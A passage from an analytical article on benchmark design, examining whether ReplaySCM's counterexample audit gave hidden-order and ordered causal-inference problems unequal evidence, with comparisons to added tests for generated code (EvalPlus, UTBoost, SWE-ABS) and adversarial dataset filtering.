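The answers are not independent, however, because they concern only 100 systems, and a single system can contribute up to 18 of them. If a system has no alternative that a language model would produce, all its answers will be correct, and those after the first will add little information.

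Xu and Guan (2026) face the same problem in *SILICA*, with a benchmark of 12,288 questions built from 192 templates. They treat the number of questions as a measure of how thoroughly they cover each template, not as a count of independent observations.

Counting each system once gives a more cautious limit. GPT-5.4 alone fitted 53 different systems with the order given, so the 328 answers cover between 53 and 100 systems. The limit is 5.5% if they cover 53 systems and 3% if they cover 100. It applies to the share of systems for which such language models would submit an alternative after an audit of this kind, counting only systems from this generator that the models can fit.

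It does not measure the share for which an alternative exists. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the 100 original Hidden-order problems show how much the two can differ. It fitted 11 problems, and all 11 models were correct. But when given one model for each problem, Gemini found a second for 95 of the 100, so at least 6 of those 11 problems had an alternative.

Batzoglou built this second-model task only from the original problems. The task exposed many alternatives that the ordinary runs had missed, so it would be a much harder test of the Counterexample Audit than ordinary answers are.

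### Solvers with tools, and later tests

The ReplaySCM runs date from 8 February to 26 April 2026, and the language models had no tools and no feedback on their answers. A solver that could write and run code might do much better, both at fitting the worlds and at finding alternatives. For example, it could count every rule with at most four parents that fits each variable. Xu and Guan note that a coding agent could try every possibility in their benchmark and get a perfect score, so they treat that as a separate test from reasoning without tools.

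No later run of the three-level experiment appears to have been published by early December 2026, so it is still unknown whether a newer or better-equipped solver would find alternatives that the Counterexample Audit missed.

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tests a related ability by letting language models choose a limited number of interventions themselves, in noisy systems where effects are proportional to their causes. Its main score, directed F1, is 100% only if the solver finds every arrow, gets its direction right and adds no others. GPT-5.4 scored 22.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7%, while the PC algorithm, combined with a simple rule for choosing interventions, scored 42.7%.

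Random graphs scored 23.6%, slightly more than GPT-5.4. Deb and colleagues consider this baseline too high and present the results as a check on the benchmark rather than a settled ranking. The language models tended to propose too many arrows, while the PC algorithm proposed too few. Access to statistical tools often led the language models to hold back from answering instead of choosing more useful interventions.

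In Yang and colleagues' simulated laboratory, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 92% of tasks on six-variable systems from observation alone, but it scored 0.471 out of 1 for recovering the arrows. Mixing observation with interventions improved the recovered structure. Many agents stopped too early, and making them check their hypothesis against the data helped.

Xu and Guan examine whether a solver can recognize that the evidence is insufficient, which ReplaySCM does not test. Each problem concerns an invented language with eight two-way features, such as which of two meanings a word has, so 256 languages are possible. A stated rule and three dictionary entries always narrow these to exactly 16. The solver should answer a question if the answer is the same in all 16 languages, and abstain otherwise. Because the list of remaining languages is complete, the right response can be determined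 without searching for alternatives.

ReplaySCM tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. Those that kept to the required format gave an answer about as often when the evidence left the question open as when the evidence settled it. A model with 235 billion parameters that could write out its reasoning did better, but it got all eight linked questions right in only 11 of 192 groups.

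## When added worlds are tailored to one setting

Extra Worlds gave the ordered and hidden-order versions of each ReplaySCM problem the same new training worlds. The Counterexample Audit may have given the two versions different worlds, because it added worlds to refute particular wrong answers, and solvers who know the order can give different wrong answers from solvers who don't.

Batzoglou compares the two versions to see how much harder the task becomes when the order is hidden. If the versions also contain different evidence, some of the difference in scores could come from that.

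### How the two versions drift apart

In the house where switch A feeds both lamps, B and C, the true model is the only one that still fits after adding a world that sets lamp B opposite to the switch in both switch positions. This holds if the solver knows that the order is A, B, C.

When the order is hidden, three rivals also fit: lamp B might copy lamp C, be on when A and C are both on, or be on when at least one of them is. If a solver submits "B copies C", the builder adds a world that sets lamp C opposite to the switch, which refutes all three. When the order is given, nobody can submit these rivals because B comes before C, so the builder never adds the new world to that version.

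ReplaySCM's audit could produce the same difference. Its coverage step counts combinations of variables that come earlier in the true order, so it mainly helps rule out rival models whose arrows follow that order. A solver who doesn't know the order can also submit rivals with arrows that go against it. The audit adds a world specifically to rule out such a rival only if some solver has submitted it.

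An extra world gives the solver more information but makes the prompt longer, so it could help or hurt. Batzoglou does not report how many training worlds each version had after the audit.

### Does ambiguity explain the gap?

Language models usually do worse when the order is hidden. One possible reason is that more causal models fit, including some with backward arrows, so a solver could reason well and still choose the wrong one.

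Batzoglou points out that hidden-order problems remain harder after the audit and concludes that ambiguity does not explain the gap. This argument holds only if both versions contain equal evidence and neither has a surviving alternative. Extra Worlds gives both versions equal evidence, but solvers found alternatives for 34% of the problems in each setting. The Counterexample Audit left no known alternatives, but the evidence may be unequal, and undiscovered alternatives may remain.

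The table gives the share of problems for which each language model fitted every training world.

| Language model | Extra Worlds: order given | Extra Worlds: order hidden | Counterexample Audit: order given | Counterexample Audit: order hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 43% | 53% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% | 27% | 46% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 18% | 30% | 21% |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 13% | 23% | 17% |
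| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 17% | 21% | 12% |
| Grok 4.3 | 2% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| all nine language models | 21% | 15% | 21% | 15% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro with Extra Worlds and Grok 4.3 at both levels did slightly better without the order. The differences are three or four problems out of 100, so they could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4's 10-point gap after the audit is not conclusive by itself either. If we treat its two sets of answers as independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Chance would produce a gap at least as large as its 20-point gap with Extra Worlds about one time in 200.

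The results on held-out worlds are more consistent. With Extra Worlds, all nine language models reproduced more held-out worlds with the order than without it, and Batzoglou's 95% interval for the difference excludes zero for seven of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had fitted slightly fewer problems with the order, reproduced 47% of the held-out worlds with it and 34% without it.

The total gap in training fit is 54 answers at both levels. With Extra Worlds, the nine models produced 186 fitting answers with the order and 132 without it. After the audit, they produced 191 and 137. The exact match is partly luck, but it counts in favor of Batzoglou's conclusion. If leftover ambiguity caused the gap with Extra Worlds and unequal evidence caused the gap after the audit, we would have little reason to expect the two gaps to be similar in size.

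Another, more basic reason to doubt that ambiguity explains the gap in training fit is that ambiguity gives a solver more ways to succeed, since any model that fits counts as a success. GPT-5.4 fitted slightly more of the original problems with the order hidden (62) than with it given (58), but fewer of those models were correct (26 compared with 31).

Ambiguity can still make fitting harder indirectly, because a search program may reach its limits when too many rules fit each variable. With Extra Worlds, the symbolic search fitted 94 problems when it was given the order and 63 when it wasn't. After the audit, it fitted 95 in each setting.

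If the audit closed this gap by reducing the number of candidate rules, then ambiguity had caused it. But the hidden-order problems may also have received worlds chosen to refute the symbolic search's own wrong answers, which could have helped it more than other programs. The published figures don't separate the effect of these tailored worlds, so we can't tell whether ambiguity explained the gap for the symbolic search.

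Batzoglou acknowledges most of these limits. The paper describes the original problems and Extra Worlds as the comparisons that isolate the effect of disclosure, because the worlds the audit adds may be specific to one setting. It also warns that comparisons between levels mix the effects of more evidence, longer prompts and the way the audit chose its worlds. It still presents the gap after the audit as further support for the view that hidden structure is hard to infer. For the language models, Extra Worlds gives better evidence that hiding the order makes the task harder, because its two versions contain the same worlds.

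### Tailoring to solvers and to the held-out test

Added worlds can also be tailored to the solvers whose wrong answers they refute. A solver that works differently might submit wrong answers that those solvers never produced, and those answers might still fit the added worlds.

The run dates suggest that the builder had fixed the audited worlds before DeepSeek V4 Pro gave any answers. V4 Pro submitted 11 alternatives with Extra Worlds, and none still fits after the audit. If the dates give the right order, worlds chosen against other solvers refuted all 11. However, Batzoglou describes the audit as testing every alternative that a language model had submitted, which would include V4 Pro's, so the dates may not show the full order of events.

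A builder could also tailor the training worlds to the held-out test by finding which held-out worlds solvers got wrong and adding training worlds much like them. Held-out scores would rise, but solvers might be no better at predicting the results of other interventions. Batzoglou guards against this by excluding the held-out interventions from the added worlds and never using held-out scores to choose which answer to keep.

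A training world that sets X3 and X6 could still show the same combination of parent values as a held-out world that sets X2, X3 and X6. But this overlap cannot explain the perfect held-out results after the audit, because all 328 fitting answers matched the generating model in every mechanism.

### Extra tests for generated code

A program written by a language model can likewise pass every test and still be wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) studied this with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python programming tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. One task asks for a sorted list of the elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT's program passed all the original tests, even though it sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which does not preserve their order.

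To create more tests, the researchers showed ChatGPT a correct solution to each task and asked for difficult inputs. A program called EvalPlus then made small changes to about 30 of these inputs to generate about 1,000 more. The correct solution supplied the expected outputs. The average number of tests per task rose to 764.

GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the larger set.

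Liu and colleagues then compared several ways of choosing a much smaller set of tests that would work nearly as well. The table shows the results for GPT-4, which produced 20 wrong programs that passed the original tests but failed the full set.

| Tests | Average per task | GPT-4's score | Of the 20 wrong programs, number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 9.6 | 88.4% | 0 |
| chosen to run as many branches of the code as the full set | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 |
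| chosen to catch small bugs inserted on purpose | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 |
| chosen to catch other language models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 |
| full set | 764 | 76.2% | 20 |

The researchers chose the tests in the fourth row without using GPT-4's own programs. About four extra tests per task, aimed at other models' mistakes, still caught 16 of GPT-4's 20 wrong programs. This is good evidence that targeted additions are efficient, and it suggests that language models share many errors. The other four wrong programs passed, which shows that tests based on other solvers' errors can miss some of a new solver's.

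That drawback could be greater for a less familiar kind of solver. The other models included ChatGPT, which comes from the same company as GPT-4 and also wrote the starting inputs. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) warns that tests built this way may be biased toward the typical errors of language models, which are often alike, and miss the more varied errors that people make. Tests can also miss many errors by language models. The researchers took generated programs that had passed the LiveCodeBench benchmark's tests and ran them on the programming site LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

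Later work extended the approach to SWE-Bench, where AI agents repair bugs in real software projects. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected the program that reads the test results. It found 169 repairs in the Verified version of the benchmark that had wrongly counted as successes, and 11 of 45 leaderboard positions changed. In the Lite version, it found 176 such repairs, and 18 of 44 positions changed.

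Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used two stages much like Extra Worlds and the Counterexample Audit. They first wrote tests for parts of the code that the existing tests did not reach. Then they created plausible but wrong repairs and wrote tests to catch them. They strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the 500 Verified tasks. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing repairs by the top 30 agents.

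The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place. It lost 83 of its 394 accepted repairs, or 21%. This is close to the average for all 30 agents, so the tests do not appear unusually hard on the leader. Creating wrong repairs, instead of collecting those of particular agents, may have helped avoid such a bias.

These benchmarks use their new tests only for grading and give every agent the same ones, so an extra test can lower a score but never raise it. ReplaySCM's added worlds are part of the question, so they can also help the solver find the right answer. Unequal additions are therefore harder to interpret in ReplaySCM, because we don't know which version they favor.

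### Test sets built against one model

Adversarial filtering makes a test harder by removing questions that a chosen language model, called the adversary, answers easily. The aim is to remove questions that a model can answer from accidental clues, such as a word that appears mostly with one answer. A common method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the questions. It discards the questions that most of these classifiers answer correctly, then repeats this on the rest.

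*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) argues for this method. After filtering, the best score fell by 30 points on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and by 20 points on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. Models trained on the filtered data also did better on separate tests with unusual or deliberately difficult examples, which suggests that filtering removed some misleading clues.

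Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined how much the results depend on the adversary. They used each of 18 language models to filter four sets of language questions, then tested all 18 on what remained. Stronger adversaries generally made the tests harder for every model. On MNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering by the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would get about a third right.

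The ranking of the models depended on the adversary. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest adversaries left all the models with similar scores, so a few questions could change a model's rank by several places. Filtering also hurt the adversary more than it hurt other models. A model tested on questions filtered with its own representations usually fell several places, and no model rose.

The remaining questions were also less reliable. On the two sets where five people had labeled each question, the filter tended to keep the ones they disagreed on. Some of these may have been hard, but others may have been ambiguous or mislabeled.

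Phang and colleagues found a similar effect when people wrote questions to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, the target model in two rounds of one such dataset, scored clearly below chance on the resulting questions, while most other models scored at about chance.

A simple example shows why the adversary's score falls the most. Suppose the adversary and a second model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and make their errors independently. If we remove every question the adversary answers correctly, 20 questions remain. The adversary now scores 0%, while the second model gets about 16 right, or 80%.

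Adding true worlds avoids this flaw because a true world can refute only a wrong causal model, whereas filtering removes questions that a model answered correctly. A builder can therefore defend targeted worlds by arguing that any true result is legitimate evidence, whatever the reason for choosing it. In ReplaySCM, the generating model produces every added world, so each one is true by construction. Software testers have less assurance because their reference solutions can be wrong. Liu and colleagues found errors in 18 of HumanEval's 164 original solutions, including one that treated 31 December 1999 as an invalid date.

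This defense holds when we ask whether a particular model is wrong, but it is not enough when we compare solvers. Suppose that two language models have each written 100 programs that pass the old tests, and that 20 of each model's programs are wrong. New tests aimed at the first model's errors might catch all 20 of its wrong programs but only 12 of the second's. Every rejection would be correct, but the models would score 80 and 88 despite having written the same number of wrong programs. Worlds chosen separately for each ReplaySCM setting can distort the comparison between settings in the same way, even if all the worlds are true.

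### How to make the comparison fair

The most direct remedy is to give both versions every added world, including those that the audit chose for only one of them. In the house with two lamps, the version with the known order would also receive the world that sets lamp C. A solver who knows the order does not need that world, but the true model still fits it. Both versions would then have the same evidence, so a rival refuted in one could not survive in the other. If a later search found another rival in either version, the builder would add the world that rules it out to both. Extra Worlds already uses this rule, but Batzoglou did not apply it to the counterexample worlds.

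A control with random worlds would show how much the choice of worlds matters. One copy of each problem would receive the counterexample worlds, and another would receive the same number of random worlds. The prompts would be about the same length, so a difference in scores would reflect the choice of worlds. Batzoglou did not run this control. Extra Worlds cannot serve as one, because it has fewer worlds and they were chosen to improve coverage.

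To test whether the added worlds are tailored to particular solvers, the builder could leave one solver out when choosing the worlds and then test that solver on the result, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4. Reusing existing answers would take less work. For each language model, the builder would choose counterexample worlds using only the other solvers' alternatives, then check how many of that model's alternatives still fit.

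Batzoglou left out one model at a time, but only in the Alternative-SCM task. That analysis excludes problems whose known alternative came from the model under evaluation. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 52 of the remaining 54 problems with the order given and on 45 of 54 with it hidden, so its success did not depend on problems where it had supplied the known alternative. The analysis does not test whether the audit's worlds work against a solver that had no part in choosing them.

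New solvers could also search the audited problems again. Batzoglou did not add a new kind of solver after fixing the worlds. For adversarial filtering, Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to judge how hard the test is. They also suggest combining several adversaries, which would reduce the bias against any one of them but require more resources. ReplaySCM's audit already combines several solvers, so it should be less tailored to any single one than a filter based on one model.

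A useful check would use the existing answers to compare the two settings on problems with no discovered alternative in either. With Extra Worlds, 34 problems in each setting had a discovered alternative. Even if these were entirely different problems, at least 32 of the 100 had none in either setting. For those problems, both versions contain the same worlds. Batzoglou does not report the gap for this group, which may include unusually hard problems because solvers cannot reveal an alternative to a problem they fail to fit. But if hidden-order versions were still harder within the group, neither unequal evidence nor a known alternative could be the reason.
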